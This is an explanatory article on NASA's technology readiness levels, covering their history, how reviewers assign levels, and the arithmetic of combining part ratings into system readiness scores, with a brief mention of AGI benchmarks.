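# Technology readiness levels and the distance to an ambitious goal, from NASA's scale to artificial general intelligence

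## What the nine levels mean and where they came from

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a grade from 1 to 9 for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. NASA, the United States space agency, developed the scale from the 1970s onward to keep track of spacecraft hardware, and defence departments, other space agencies and European research funders later adopted it. Reviewers assign a level based on what someone has shown to work and under what conditions. At level 1, someone has reported a physical fact that might one day be useful, but no device exists. At level 9, the finished system has done its job on a real mission.

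People ask a similar question about goals that nobody has reached yet, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. AI researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare systems. A benchmark score is based on how many tasks a system got right, whereas a readiness level is based on what kind of test a technology has passed and in what surroundings.

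The table's second column gives the definitions of the nine levels in John Mankins's own words, from *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995), a short NASA white paper. The other columns restate them more plainly.

| Level | Definition | What exists | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | A scientific finding | Nowhere yet |
| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | An idea for a use | On paper |
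| 3 | Analytical and experimental critical function and/or characteristic proof-of-concept | Calculations, and an experiment on the function that matters most | Laboratory |
| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in laboratory environment | A rough assembly of the parts | Laboratory |
| 5 | Component and/or breadboard validation in relevant environment | A better assembly, with realistic supporting parts | Simulated conditions of use |
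| 6 | System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A representative model or prototype | Simulated conditions of use, or space where no simulation will do |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in a space environment | A prototype at or near full scale | Space |
| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration | The real system | Qualification tests, on the ground or in space |
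| 9 | Actual system "flight proven" through successful mission operations | The real system | Space, on its mission |

### One part, from level 1 to level 9

Suppose an engineer wants a hinge that unfolds a satellite's solar panel without a motor. At level 1, metallurgists have reported that a certain alloy, once bent, springs back to its old shape when it warms up, but they have no hinge in mind. At level 2, the engineer proposes making a hinge from the alloy, so that sunlight will warm the metal and the metal will push the panel open. This is still conjecture. At level 3, she calculates how hard a strip of the alloy should push, then heats a strip on a bench and measures the force. Mankins required both the analysis and the laboratory work that checks it.

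At level 4 she builds a breadboard, a rough laboratory assembly that shows a function works, without the final form or size. In *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*, a presentation from the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Beauchamp and Frerking (2023) describe a breadboard as something an engineer might lay out flat on a table. She bolts the strip to a plank, attaches a sheet of aluminium in place of the panel, and warms the strip with a laboratory heater. The assembly opens, but the test doesn't show whether it would survive in orbit.

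That comes at level 5, where the technology is tested in a "relevant environment", which needs to reproduce only the aspects of real use most likely to make it fail. For the hinge these are probably cold and vacuum, since a lubricant that works well in a warm room may stiffen or evaporate in space. So she puts the hinge in a chamber, pumps out the air, chills the hinge and shines a lamp on it in place of the Sun. The hardware also has to improve. Mankins still wrote "breadboard" at this level, but NASA's newer wording is "brassboard", an assembly of roughly the right shape whose builders understand how its behaviour will change with size.

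Level 6 calls for a prototype, which is closer still to the final design and has to meet stated requirements instead of merely working. Our engineer shakes hers as a rocket would and then opens it in the chamber. If the panel must fold and unfold many times, metal fatigue could make the hinge fail early, and by this level she has to show by testing that it will not. At level 7, the prototype opens in orbit on a demonstration satellite. Orbit is the operational environment, the real setting in which the finished system must work. For level 8, she builds the hinge that the actual mission will carry, and it passes qualification tests that exceed the conditions expected in flight by a margin. That hinge reaches level 9 when it opens in orbit and the satellite draws power from the panel.

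A relevant environment need not look much like the place where the system will end up. JPL engineers spent years on terrain-relative navigation, which lets a spacecraft landing on Mars work out where it is by comparing camera images with a stored map. They reached level 6 in 2015 by flying a prototype on a crewed helicopter over many kinds of terrain on Earth. They had to prove that the system could match images in real time while moving, and a helicopter was good enough for that. By contrast, Mankins described a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets and has to be tested in space even for level 6. Whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together, and no ground facility combines them.

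Some technologies skip levels. Mankins noted that not all of them have a level 6 demonstration, and that NASA would normally pay for a level 7 flight only when a part was critical to the mission and fairly risky. He thought both steps were done more to give managers confidence than to meet the needs of research. By definition, every technology that flies goes through levels 8 and 9.

A level also applies to one design in one use. If the engineer changes the alloy, the old hinge keeps its 9 and the new one starts lower, though how much lower is less clear. *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA's explainer for general readers, puts a major improvement to the space shuttle's fuel cells back at level 1. Mankins had upgrades start over "at the appropriate level", which seems the better rule, since a new seal doesn't require new basic research. The same difficulty arises when the same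 hinge is used in a new setting. Beauchamp and Frerking mention hardware that engineers had qualified for Earth orbit but not for the surface of Mars.

### From flight reviews to a numbered scale

Before a launch, NASA staff hold a flight readiness review to check that the vehicle is fit to fly. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, a history of the scale, traces the idea of technology readiness to a 1969 proposal for a similar review much earlier in a project. NASA was then planning a space station to follow Apollo, and a technology readiness review would have checked whether engineers could develop one at all. The station never went ahead. In an interview for *From NASA to Startups*, a Lab to Market Leadership podcast episode, Mankins recalled that staff at NASA's research centres adopted the phrase in the late 1960s to make themselves understood by the rest of the agency, which was busy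 with launches and launch reviews. The two accounts are compatible but not independent, because Héder's source for 1969 is a later article by Mankins, who was still in college in the mid-1970s and so knew of these events at second hand.

The numbered levels date from the 1970s, but sources differ on the year. NASA's explainer credits Stan Sadin, of its headquarters staff, with conceiving a seven-level scale in 1974. Salazar and Russi-Vigoya (2021), in *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) as the foundation of Human Readiness Level (HRL)*, give only the mid-1970s. Mankins recalls that planning workshops around 1975 used ten "state of the art" levels, and that Sadin found ten too many, joined the word "level" to the older word "readiness", and cut the number to six, later seven. By that account, 1974 is somewhat early for a seven-level scale.

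Documents from the period show that the phrase "level of readiness" and the purpose behind it were in place by the late 1970s, but the exact year of the first numbered scale rests on what people wrote or remembered afterwards. NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology* (1976) came out of a planning study that began in June 1974 and looked ahead to 2000, which matches the setting Mankins describes. In *OAST System Technology Planning*, a paper of about 1978 on the work of NASA's Office of Aeronautics and Space Technology, Sadin wrote of bringing technology to "a level of readiness for transfer to planned programs", but his prose attaches no numbers to the levels.

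Mankins acknowledges that one motive for the scale was to win research funding. NASA's budget had shrunk after Apollo, and its technologists needed to persuade decision makers to pay for work on rockets, electronics and life support. Specialists in each field described progress in their own terms, so a short generic scale let the technologists use the same terms for all of them when making their case.

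The other motive was that new concepts too often failed to pass from NASA's researchers to the next mission, Héder reports, and went unused. Managers of missions in the 1970s wanted to adapt the large stock of technology left by Apollo and the Explorer, Pioneer and Mariner spacecraft, while separate research projects were trying out new concepts. NASA managers compared successful and failed handoffs and found that in the successful ones the researchers had carried their work further, to something close to flight readiness. Héder does not report how many cases they compared, so this is more a managers' finding than a measured result, but it is plausible. The labels then in use were "basic research", "feasibility", "development" and "demonstration". A researcher with a working bench model and a researcher with a tested prototype could both claim to have demonstrated something, but a mission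 manager could safely rely only on the prototype.

The remedy appeared in *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems* (Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen, 1988), which was presented at a congress in October 1988. Most histories date the paper to 1989, when it was printed. According to Héder, it has readiness levels but never uses the full phrase "technology readiness level". It lists seven levels. The first five are close to today's, although level 2 required a "validated" application, while the modern wording asks only for a formulated one. Level 6 meant that a whole system had proved adequate in a simulated environment, and level 7, the highest, meant that it had done so in space.

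The "push" in the title refers to a change of policy. Under what NASA people called program pull, the agency developed a technology because a large programme such as Apollo, Viking or the space shuttle needed it. The programme set the requirements and proved the technology by flying it. Under technology push, researchers develop something promising before any mission needs it. Sadin and colleagues wanted room for push alongside pull, in response to President Reagan's 1988 space policy and also, as Héder reads the paper, to the loss of the shuttle Challenger two years earlier. The levels gave developers a way to show future users how far a technology had progressed when there was no mission to prove it.

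The paper also used the levels to divide the work. General research programmes covered levels 1 to 4 and programmes aimed at particular needs covered levels 3 to 7, so both worked on technologies at levels 3 and 4. This deliberate overlap put the researchers and the people taking over from them on the same hardware for a while, at the stage where handoffs had been going wrong.

In the 1989 version of the scale, different kinds of hardware had to reach different levels before a mission could carry them. NASA could accept electronic circuits at level 5, after successful ground tests in a simulated environment. A propulsion system had to reach level 6, and preferably level 7, which meant a test in space. The likely reason is that a ground chamber can heat, chill and irradiate a circuit board much as orbit would, but it can't reproduce how propellant moves without weight, which matters for an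 engine that must restart in flight. A manager therefore had to know what kind of hardware was being rated to tell whether level 5 meant it was ready. Héder points out that the rule also gave NASA an argument for building a space station, as a laboratory for technologies that must work in space before a mission can depend on them.

### Nine levels, and no dates

Mankins added levels 8 and 9, according to both his own account and Héder's. He came to NASA headquarters around 1986 or 1987 and used the scale in talks with flight project planners at the agency's centres in Alabama and Houston. The planners began to talk about having their own readiness levels for the later stages. Mankins did not want two scales in one agency, so he extended the existing one to cover systems in operation. He calls this "a defensive measure", but he also agrees with the planners that a scale should show whether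 the finished system has worked in its real setting.

NASA's *Integrated Technology Plan for the Civil Space Program* (1991) already contains all nine levels, in almost exactly the words of the table above, so the 1995 white paper that often gets the credit for the two extra levels did not introduce them. The 1989 printing of Sadin's paper still had seven, which means the longer scale entered NASA's published planning between 1989 and 1991, though Mankins may have thought of it earlier. Under the plan, NASA's research office would typically bring a technology to level 5, and the offices responsible for missions would then take over. About a third of the space research budget was to go to "technology push" and the rest to focused programmes that followed "mission pull".

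In 1995, Mankins added a paragraph of description for each level, usually with an example, and a remark on its typical cost. No journal or report series seemed to suit his paper, and nobody had told him to publish it, so he put it on the internet himself.

He attached no durations to the levels, and nothing in the history suggests that anyone designed the scale to predict dates. NASA had other tools for that. For the 1976 forecast, its staff asked experts what technology "will be" available between 1980 and 2000 and what was "possible" if money were no limit. Sadin's planning model of about 1978 separated surveys of the current state of technologies from forecasts of their future state. The 1991 plan listed the projected duration of the research separately among its criteria for choosing projects. Mankins later devised a companion measure for how hard the next level would be to reach, and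 NASA now uses a separate assessment, called AD2, when it draws up preliminary cost and schedule plans.

The familiar picture of the scale obscures this. Mankins drew the levels as a thermometer, and a thermometer has even degrees. Terrain-relative navigation, the map-matching method for Mars landings, did not climb in even degrees. Beauchamp and Frerking date its whole career, looking back from after its success:

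| Level | Year reached | What JPL and its partners had done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1989 | Explored concepts for pinpoint landing on Mars |
| 2 | 2004 | Formulated the navigation concept and the performance it would need |
| 3 | 2005 | Matched features in descent images to images from orbit |
| 4 | 2007 | Ran the method afterwards on data from a sounding rocket flight |
| 5 | 2013 | Built a real-time system on prototype computing hardware |
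| 6 | 2015 | Tested the prototype on a helicopter |
| 7 | 2015 | Used it to guide a rocket to two pinpoint landings on Earth |
| 8 | 2020 | Completed and tested the system for the Mars 2020 mission |
| 9 | 2021 | Landed on Mars with it |

The climb took 32 years, including 15 between levels 1 and 2, where the work consists of having an idea and writing it down. The method reached levels 6 and 7, which each required flying hardware, in the same year. The level 7 rating shows that reviewers interpret the definitions, since Mankins's wording calls for a demonstration in space and these landings took place on Earth. In 1990, the level 1 rating accurately described the evidence for the method, but an engineer could not have used it to predict where the method would stand in 2021.

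## How a technology is given its level

Someone had to decide that two rocket landings on Earth were enough for level 7. Engineers and managers make such decisions in a readiness assessment, a review that assigns each technology a level based on evidence. US agencies have never agreed on a single procedure. The closest to one is the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an auditor that works for Congress, wrote over about seven years with help from more than 180 experts. NASA has two more guides for spacecraft. *Appendix G Technology Assessment/Insertion* is part of its Systems Engineering Handbook. Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) wrote the other, the *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide*, so that all the agency's centres would use the same definitions.

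The Department of Defense has its own guidebook, with a new edition dated February 2025. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the government, links to that edition in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026). The packet lists technology readiness as one of five things that help a new product into military use, along with the ability to manufacture it and a committed buyer.

### Choosing what to rate

A spacecraft or a submarine has too many parts for reviewers to examine each one closely, so they start from a chart that divides the system into subsystems, assemblies and components. Most programmes already have such a chart, because managers use it to assign work and track costs. The chart doesn't suit the chemical plants where the Department of Energy treats nuclear waste, because the technology in doubt there is often a process rather than a component. The department's reviewers instead use a diagram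 of how material flows through the plant.

Reviewers pick out the critical technology elements from the chart. GAO counts a technology as critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements on time and within budget, and if either the technology or the way engineers are using it is new. GAO compiled two lists of questions to help reviewers apply this definition. Six questions are technical, such as whether anyone has modified the technology or plans to use it in surroundings it wasn't designed for. Five are about the programme, such as whether gaps in understanding could significantly affect the cost or schedule. A technology is a candidate if the answer to at least one question on each list is yes.

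Kimmel and colleagues sort the parts into three groups instead. "Heritage" is hardware that has already done the same job in flight, in surroundings at least as harsh, and that the maker still produces the same way. "Standard engineering" is a new design that stays within what someone has already demonstrated. Everything else is "new technology", which is critical if the mission requires it. A bracket made from a well-known metal is therefore standard engineering, unless the mission takes it somewhere like the surface of Venus, where nobody has measured how that metal behaves.

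The programme manager usually draws up the first list of critical technologies, and the reviewers then confirm or change it. Leaving a technology off the list can do more harm than rating it wrongly, because it then gets no rating at all. In 2015 the US Navy assessed the technologies for its Columbia-class submarines, a plan to build 12 boats for $126 billion. GAO later found that the Navy had failed to list several technologies as critical and so had understated the risk, at a time when Congress was committing more and more money. The power system, the reactor and the missile compartment were among the parts that still needed development or testing. The Army also left critical technologies off its list for the Crusader artillery system, which the Department of Defense attributed partly to the Army's long experience with them. A list that is too long, however, draws money away from the parts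 that need the most work.

### A flight-proven hinge goes to Mars

Under the flowchart in NASA's handbook, familiar hardware keeps level 9 only if the identical unit has already worked in the identical configuration and environment. Otherwise it drops to level 5, "at least initially", though further analysis may justify a 6 or 7 if the new conditions are close enough to the old ones. Under the flowchart, a change of configuration alone causes the drop, but the accompanying text mentions it only where the architecture and the environment have both changed.

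The drop to 5 is a convention, and the definitions could justify a larger drop. Level 5 requires a test in the relevant environment, and a part that has only worked in a different environment hasn't passed that test. Kimmel and colleagues give the example of a technology that has worked in low Earth orbit, which is at level 9 for another Earth-observing mission but may be at level 4 for a landing on Venus.

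A team might want to use the solar panel hinge from the previous section, which reached level 9 in Earth orbit, on a Mars lander. The folding panel in the lander's power subsystem consists of solar cells, a frame, a cable, a latch and the hinge. Everything but the hinge has worked on Mars before in the same form, so the team lists those parts as heritage and writes down why. The answer is yes on both of GAO's lists for the hinge, because Mars is a new environment for it and the lander will have no power if the panel stays shut. The hinge is therefore critical, and it starts at level 5 under the handbook's rule.

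Next, the team and the mission's managers agree on what the hinge must do and under what conditions. They work out the relevant environment by asking which differences between Mars and Earth orbit could stop the hinge from working. The hinge opens when sunlight warms the metal, and sunlight on Mars is less than half as strong as near Earth. The thin air will also carry away some of the heat. The hinge must now lift the panel's weight, and dust could get into the joint. The team can leave out launch vibration if the new rocket shakes no harder than the old one did.

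To decide whether the hinge is at level 5, reviewers compare the evidence with exit criteria, the conditions a technology must meet to claim a level. Kimmel and colleagues wrote these as questions, with a separate set for each level from 1 to 7. A technology must satisfy all the questions for its level, and the answers must rest on objective evidence such as a test report. Level 5 has 15 questions, one of which requires the engineers to predict the result before they run the test.

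Say the engineers predict that the hinge will open the panel in 20 minutes, give or take 5, and the mission allows 45. They test it in a chamber of thin, cold carbon dioxide, with a lamp as weak as the Martian sun and a dummy panel that weighs on Earth what the real one will weigh on Mars. The panel opens in 30 minutes. That is fast enough for the mission but outside the predicted range, so the engineers must explain the difference before they can claim the level. They find that the gas cools the metal faster than they had assumed, and they correct their calculations. Requiring an explanation seems to me a good rule of thumb for any engineer, because an unexplained success on a mild day is weak evidence that the device will work on a colder one.

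To reach level 6, the team has to test the hinge, frame and latch together as a prototype. The guide has no questions for levels 8 and 9, because NASA's ordinary reviews before launch cover level 8 and the mission shows whether the technology has reached level 9.

### Who judges, and how often

The first rating usually comes from someone on the project. At NASA's Ames Research Center, the scientist in charge of an instrument fills in a checklist and then meets a panel, which issues its own rating. Ames accepts informal evidence, such as slides or emails, if the reviewers can follow it. Ames set up the process because outside reviewers kept marking down its mission proposals for weaknesses in their readiness ratings and in their plans to raise those ratings.

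When a large sum of money depends on the result, GAO recommends a panel of three to five experts from outside the programme. They might be retired or come from other laboratories or universities, and they sign statements of independence. They should also check the tests by interviewing the people who ran them and confirming that the hardware and conditions were suitable. Dissenting views go into the report, along with a written response from the programme's management. In fields with too few qualified people who have no ties to the project, GAO suggests that a separate board check the panel's work.

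The guides differ on what kind of expert is best. GAO wants specialists in the technologies under review, whereas NASA's handbook allows non-specialists if they are experienced and know the state of the art in how such technology is used. A specialist is more likely to spot a flaw in a test but, in a small field, may also have worked on the technology or be competing with it.

The independence of the assessors has also varied over time. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009) assigned the assessment to an independent team of experts. The department's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Guidance* (2011) assigned it to the programme manager, with independent experts assisting. The programme manager had a strong interest in a high rating, although the department's research office still received the result and advised on it.

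Experts consulted by GAO thought a rating stayed valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology was changing. Kimmel and colleagues recommend three assessments before the preliminary design review, at which NASA examines a project's basic design. At the start of the project, reviewers draft a list of critical technologies and rate them. At the second assessment they settle the list, the requirements and the test plan, and at the third they check whether every technology on the list has reached level 6.

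New evidence can also lower a rating. When the US government committed to a new system of polar weather satellites, only one of the system's 14 critical technologies was mature. More testing by the contractor then showed that one of the 14 was less mature than people had believed.

### Where reviewers can disagree

NASA's handbook acknowledges that assessments involve "judgment calls". Reviewers may have to decide, for example, whether hardware is close enough to the final design to count as a prototype or is still a breadboard. These terms come from different branches of engineering and their meanings have drifted, so the handbook tells teams to agree on definitions before they rate anything.

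Even NASA's own rules can give different levels for the same hardware. At Goddard Space Flight Center, a system made entirely of parts that have flown, but never in that combination, can get an 8 if connecting them raises no new technical question. The handbook's flowchart starts at 5 for a flown unit in a new configuration. Goddard reviewers also give a part a 7 if its new environment is similar to the old one and they judge that the difference is unlikely to matter. That judgement raises the part's rating by two levels.

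Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, asked practitioners about problems of this kind. They interviewed people at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, where they spoke to hardware managers. The study lists 19 interviewees, including one independent consultant. The researchers also collected company and industry guidelines where they could. They marked every mention of a difficulty with readiness levels and grouped similar ones, which left 15 problems. Seven concern the complexity of systems, and six concern planning and review, such as what to do when a technology misses the level it needs. The last two, which the researchers call subjectivity and imprecision, concern the validity of the ratings.

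Ratings are subjective, so assessors with different backgrounds and interests may give the same technology different levels. An executive at BP doubted that three people on one project would rate all the equipment alike. At John Deere, where managers used the levels to choose between technologies, an engineering manager said that a technology's advocate "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". The advocate is often the person who knows the technology best, so a team can't simply leave him or her out of the assessment. Olechowski and colleagues list several reasons why advocates might rate too high, including optimism, competition for resources and the wish to avoid scrutiny.

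The scale is imprecise because terms such as "demonstration", "validation" and "proven" don't specify which tests to run, how harsh they should be, or what to conclude if the technology passes some and fails others. A risk manager at Bombardier described reviews in which everyone had read the definition, yet one person wanted a physical test and another thought a simulation would be enough. In the Mars example, two reviewers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the level if one thought the chamber should have contained dust. Alstom's divisions had at least three versions of the scale between them, perhaps because each wanted wording that suited its own products.

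The interviewees also disagreed about how many parts of a system to rate. The consultant said that operators in the oil industry put "every nut and bolt" into a spreadsheet. This avoids missing a risky part but takes a lot of work. Raytheon rates only critical elements, and its engineers have to revisit the list whenever the system's design changes.

These interviews are good evidence that the problems exist, since people in very different industries described them independently. But they are weak evidence of how large the problems are, because the researchers were looking for difficulties in a small group of organisations and did not have several people rate the same technology and compare the results. The researchers rightly recommend studying how repeatable the ratings are. A one-level disagreement between reviewers hardly matters at the bottom of the scale, but the difference between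 5 and 6 can decide whether a NASA project is ready for its design review.

### Do better criteria and outside panels help?

The usual proposal for reducing disagreement is for organisations to write criteria for their own kind of technology and have outsiders apply them. A systems engineering manager at John Deere wanted criteria for each product line or even each type of product. Under Goddard's convention for electronics, a box gets a 6 if engineers can build it with ordinary methods from parts already qualified for the relevant environment, so nobody needs to debate what "prototype" means. Some agencies go further and use calculators, spreadsheets that turn a set of answers into a level. Some of the experts GAO consulted liked calculators because different people would at least be answering the same questions, while others feared that reviewers would tick boxes without examining the evidence.

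NASA's Earth science division tried both remedies. In 2011 its managers noticed that instrument teams were applying the definitions inconsistently, which made proposed missions hard to compare. In 2013, the teams behind 14 instruments rated their own work in a shared workbook and then met a panel of systems engineers from three NASA centres. Leete, Romero and colleagues report in *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions* that the instruments were rated between levels 4 and 7 and that the exercise was generally successful.

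Their account describes several problems. One team filled in the workbook for every part of its instrument. Another covered only the new technology, which left the panel very unsure how mature the whole instrument was. A third gave simple, ordinary flight software the lowest rating in its system because nobody had started writing it yet. Teams found the workbook's questions hard to apply consistently, and the panel members tended to rely on memory instead of checking each question. In a couple of reviews, the panel members got so interested in the design that they began trying to solve its engineering problems.

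The staff then rebuilt the workbook around a table of what each team had built and how and where the team had tested it. But Kimmel and colleagues chose a series of questions for the agency's guide in 2020, so NASA does not seem to have decided which format works better.

I think the 2013 exercise offers modest support for using outside panels. The panel caught mistakes in the teams' self-ratings and recommended specific corrections. But the people who judged the exercise a success had also helped run it. And because there was only one panel, the exercise can't show whether another would have given the same ratings. To find out, NASA would need two panels to rate the same instruments independently.

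A formal assessment may also not be enough to improve a project. Olechowski and colleagues cite an earlier study of US defence programmes that found no significant correlation between conducting a formal readiness assessment and either system quality or programme performance. An accurate rating helps only if someone acts on it, and Leete and colleagues warn that a development team may ignore a panel's recommendations. They advise the panel to report directly to the official who asked for the review.

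## How the levels of parts are combined into one for a system

Once reviewers have rated the parts of a system, its managers usually want one number for the whole, because ambitious goals need many technologies at once and a long list of levels is hard to act on. In the interview study by Olechowski and colleagues, one BP project had levels for more than 500 components, and an engineer at Bombardier said that people there draw up lists of levels and then use them "listlessly".

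The answer depends heavily on the method. Suppose the engineer from the first section makes her hinge from a new alloy, and the new hinge has worked only on a laboratory bench. It is part of a satellite's power supply:

| Part | Level | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | 9 | 50% |
| Battery | 8 | 30% |
| Hinge | 3 | 20% |

The power supply needs all three parts. If the hinge sticks, the panel stays folded and the battery runs flat.

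### The lowest level

Under the weakest-link rule, a system's level is the lowest level of any of its parts, so the power supply is at 3. This is the official rule in NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*. Reviewers work up the system's chart, giving each subsystem the lowest level among its components and then giving the system the lowest level among its subsystems.

The rule puts the unit at level 3 because that is the highest level whose test the panel, the battery and the hinge have all passed. Even level 3 may be too high, because parts that work separately can fail together. If nobody has ever assembled the parts, NASA gives the unit a lower level than its parts have, and senior engineers judge how much lower from the complexity of the assembly.

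A director at Raytheon told Olechowski and colleagues that the rule quickly shows a programme manager where to put resources. But it leaves out nearly all other information about the parts. The power supply stays at 3 whether the panel and battery are at 9 or at 4, and a system with one immature part gets the same level as a system with twenty equally immature parts.

Giving a system the level of its least mature part can also cause needless alarm. An engineering manager at BP described what happens when a blowout preventer, the assembly that seals an oil well in an emergency, needs new outlet valves. Nobody has tested the valves under the sea, so they are at level 3, and so is the whole blowout preventer. "Management gets a minor stroke," the manager said, although engineers could test the valves in a pressure chamber and raise them to level 5 quickly and with little effort.

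NASA staff told the researchers they were still considering whether a vehicle at level 9 should drop to a lower level when someone replaces a single small part with a less mature one. The handbook implies that it should.

### The average, weighted by cost

An average lets every part count. In the cost-weighted version, an analyst multiplies each part's level by its share of the total cost and adds up the results:

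System level = (cost share₁ × level₁) + (cost share₂ × level₂) + …

For the power supply, the weighted average is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 3, or 7.5. It rises whenever any part improves, so it includes progress in the stronger parts, which the weakest-link rule leaves out.

But 7.5 suggests that a prototype of the power supply has already worked in orbit, when the supply depends on a hinge that has been tested only in the laboratory. Cost is also a poor guide to importance. If the hinge made up 2 percent of the cost, the panel 60 percent and the battery 38 percent, the average would rise to 8.5, though no part would be any more mature and the satellite would still lose power if the hinge stuck. The average is best read as showing that most of the money is going on hardware that already works.

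### A score that includes the connections

Neither method measures how well the parts fit together, so the parts can all have high levels and still not work together. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, give the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Engineers had evaluated two of its technologies independently, but one used metric units and the other English units, and the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

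Sauser's group at the Stevens Institute of Technology first proposed a remedy in 2006. Alongside the technology levels, reviewers give each interface between two parts an integration readiness level. In the 2009 version, the integration scale also runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, engineers have identified what will connect the two parts. At level 3, the parts are compatible. At level 7, engineers have verified that the connection meets its requirements, and at level 9, the connection has worked on a mission.

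The system readiness level combines the two sets of ratings. The analyst first divides every level by 9, so that it falls between 0 and 1. Call the result *T*ᵢ for the technology level of part *i*, and *I*ᵢⱼ for the integration level between parts *i* and *j*. Each part counts as fully integrated with itself, so *I*ᵢᵢ is 1, and two parts with no interface get a 0. In a system of *n* parts, each part's score is then

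*S*ᵢ = (*I*ᵢ₁*T*₁ + *I*ᵢ₂*T*₂ + … + *I*ᵢₙ*T*ₙ) ÷ *m*ᵢ

where *m*ᵢ is the number of interfaces that part *i* has, plus one for itself. The system's score is the plain average of the parts' scores:

System readiness level = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) ÷ *n*

An earlier version gave a 9 to pairs of parts with no interface. Sauser and colleagues changed this to 0 because the many 9s inflated the total.

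Suppose engineers have verified the wiring between the power supply's panel and battery, which puts that interface at 7. The hinge fits the panel's frame, but nobody has tested them together, so that interface is at 3. The hinge and the battery don't touch.

| Part | Sum of the products | Divided by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | 1.00 + (0.78 × 0.89) + (0.33 × 0.33) = 1.80 | 3 | 0.60 |
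| Battery | (0.78 × 1.00) + 0.89 = 1.67 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Hinge | (0.33 × 1.00) + 0.33 = 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |

The three scores average 0.59. Sauser and colleagues match score ranges to phases of a US defence programme, and 0.40 to 0.59 corresponds to "technology development". A score of 0.60 would put the power supply in the next phase, system development and demonstration.

The part scores can reveal immature interfaces that the technology levels don't show. Sauser and colleagues worked through a naval system of 20 technologies, using made-up ratings, and got an overall score of 0.76. One technology was at level 9, which would have looked finished to a manager who checked only technology levels, but it scored just 0.58 because both of its interfaces were at level 5.

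There is also some evidence that integration levels can help identify real problems. Members of the group applied several integration measures to past cases, including the Mars Climate Orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and two from the Hubble Space Telescope, and concluded that only their own measure would have highlighted the weak interfaces. But they had designed that measure and already knew what had gone wrong, so the comparison is a weak test of whether reviewers would have spotted the danger beforehand.

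### The objection to the arithmetic

Readiness levels are ordered labels, and their definitions don't make the step from level 5 to level 6 the same size as the step from 8 to 9. Averaging the levels treats those steps as equal. Sauser's formula requires a stronger assumption, because dividing by 9 makes level 6 worth exactly twice as much as level 3.

When part levels are averaged, the numbers assigned to the levels can change which of two systems comes out ahead, even if the order of the levels stays the same. If system A has parts at levels 9 and 3, and system B has parts at 6 and 5, A leads with an average of 6 to B's 5.5. But each level could instead be numbered by how many years JPL's Mars navigation method took to reach it from level 1, which was 16 years for level 3, 24 for level 5, 26 for level 6 and 32 for level 9. B then leads with an average of 25 to A's 24. The weakest-link rule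 puts B ahead either way because it uses only the order of the levels.

Kujawski (2010) made this objection to Sauser's score in a defence industry conference talk, *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, and added a test case. He took the teaching example from Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez's *System Maturity Indices for Decision Support in the Defense Acquisition Process*, which has three technologies at levels 9, 6 and 6, two interfaces at levels 1 and 7, and a system score of 0.52. He then added an interface at level 9 between the first and third technologies. This raised the third technology's score from 0.59 to 0.73 and the system's to 0.58, although the system had become more complicated and none of its technologies had improved. The third technology's score now exceeded the 0.67 that corresponds to its own level of 6.

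His case doesn't fit the definitions well. As Sauser and colleagues describe it, an interface at level 9 implies that the technologies it joins are also at 9. But they break this rule in their naval example, where a technology at level 6 has several interfaces at 9.

The power supply has a similar problem, though without that contradiction. If engineers raise the interface between the panel and the battery from level 7 to level 8, the score rises from 0.59 to 0.62, and the power supply moves into the next phase of development even though nobody has worked on the hinge.

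A manager who aims for a high score may therefore put off the hard parts. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez's presentation includes a plan for a robotic mission to service the Hubble telescope, for which a computer model searched for the cheapest way to reach a target score that rose each year. Over three years the target rises from 0.48 to 0.79, while the technology for grappling the telescope automatically stays at level 6 and its interface with the robotic manipulator stays at 5, presumably because both would be expensive to advance. The plan brings everything to 9 by the fifth year but leaves the grappling work until late, when there is less time to recover from a failed test.

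The boundaries between phases are also uncertain. The same presentation gives two sets, and the naval system's score of 0.76 falls under "system development and demonstration" in one and "production" in the other. Sauser and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that they were still validating the ranges.

### Sauser's defence, and another way to handle integration

Sauser and colleagues defend the score by comparing it to a student's grade point average, which also turns ordered grades into numbers and averages them. They accept that this limits its use. A 3.2 in physics is hard to compare with a 3.8 in biology, so they advise managers to use the score to follow one system over time, not to rank different systems, and to look at the part scores as well as the total. When Kujawski sent them his slides before the conference, Sauser replied by email that the score "has been working well with all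 of our customers and stakeholders", and offered to put Kujawski in touch with those users. Kujawski says he asked for the contact details and never got them.

Kujawski answered that a grade average lets good marks make up for bad ones, which is the wrong model for a system that can't work without every critical technology. A grade average also doesn't involve multiplying grades together. He recommended reporting the lowest technology level and the lowest integration level as a pair, or counting how many parts and interfaces are at each level. For the three-part example the pair is 6 and 1, and the 1 shows that engineers have barely defined an interface. He conceded that neither method estimates time or cost.

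Kujawski is right about the mathematics. The defence is reasonable for a manager who tracks a single system and also checks the part scores, but that manager is relying mostly on the part scores. The risk is greater when officials use the total alone to decide whether a programme may proceed. Kujawski (2013) writes in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* that several major defence programmes adopted the score before anyone had properly examined its validity.
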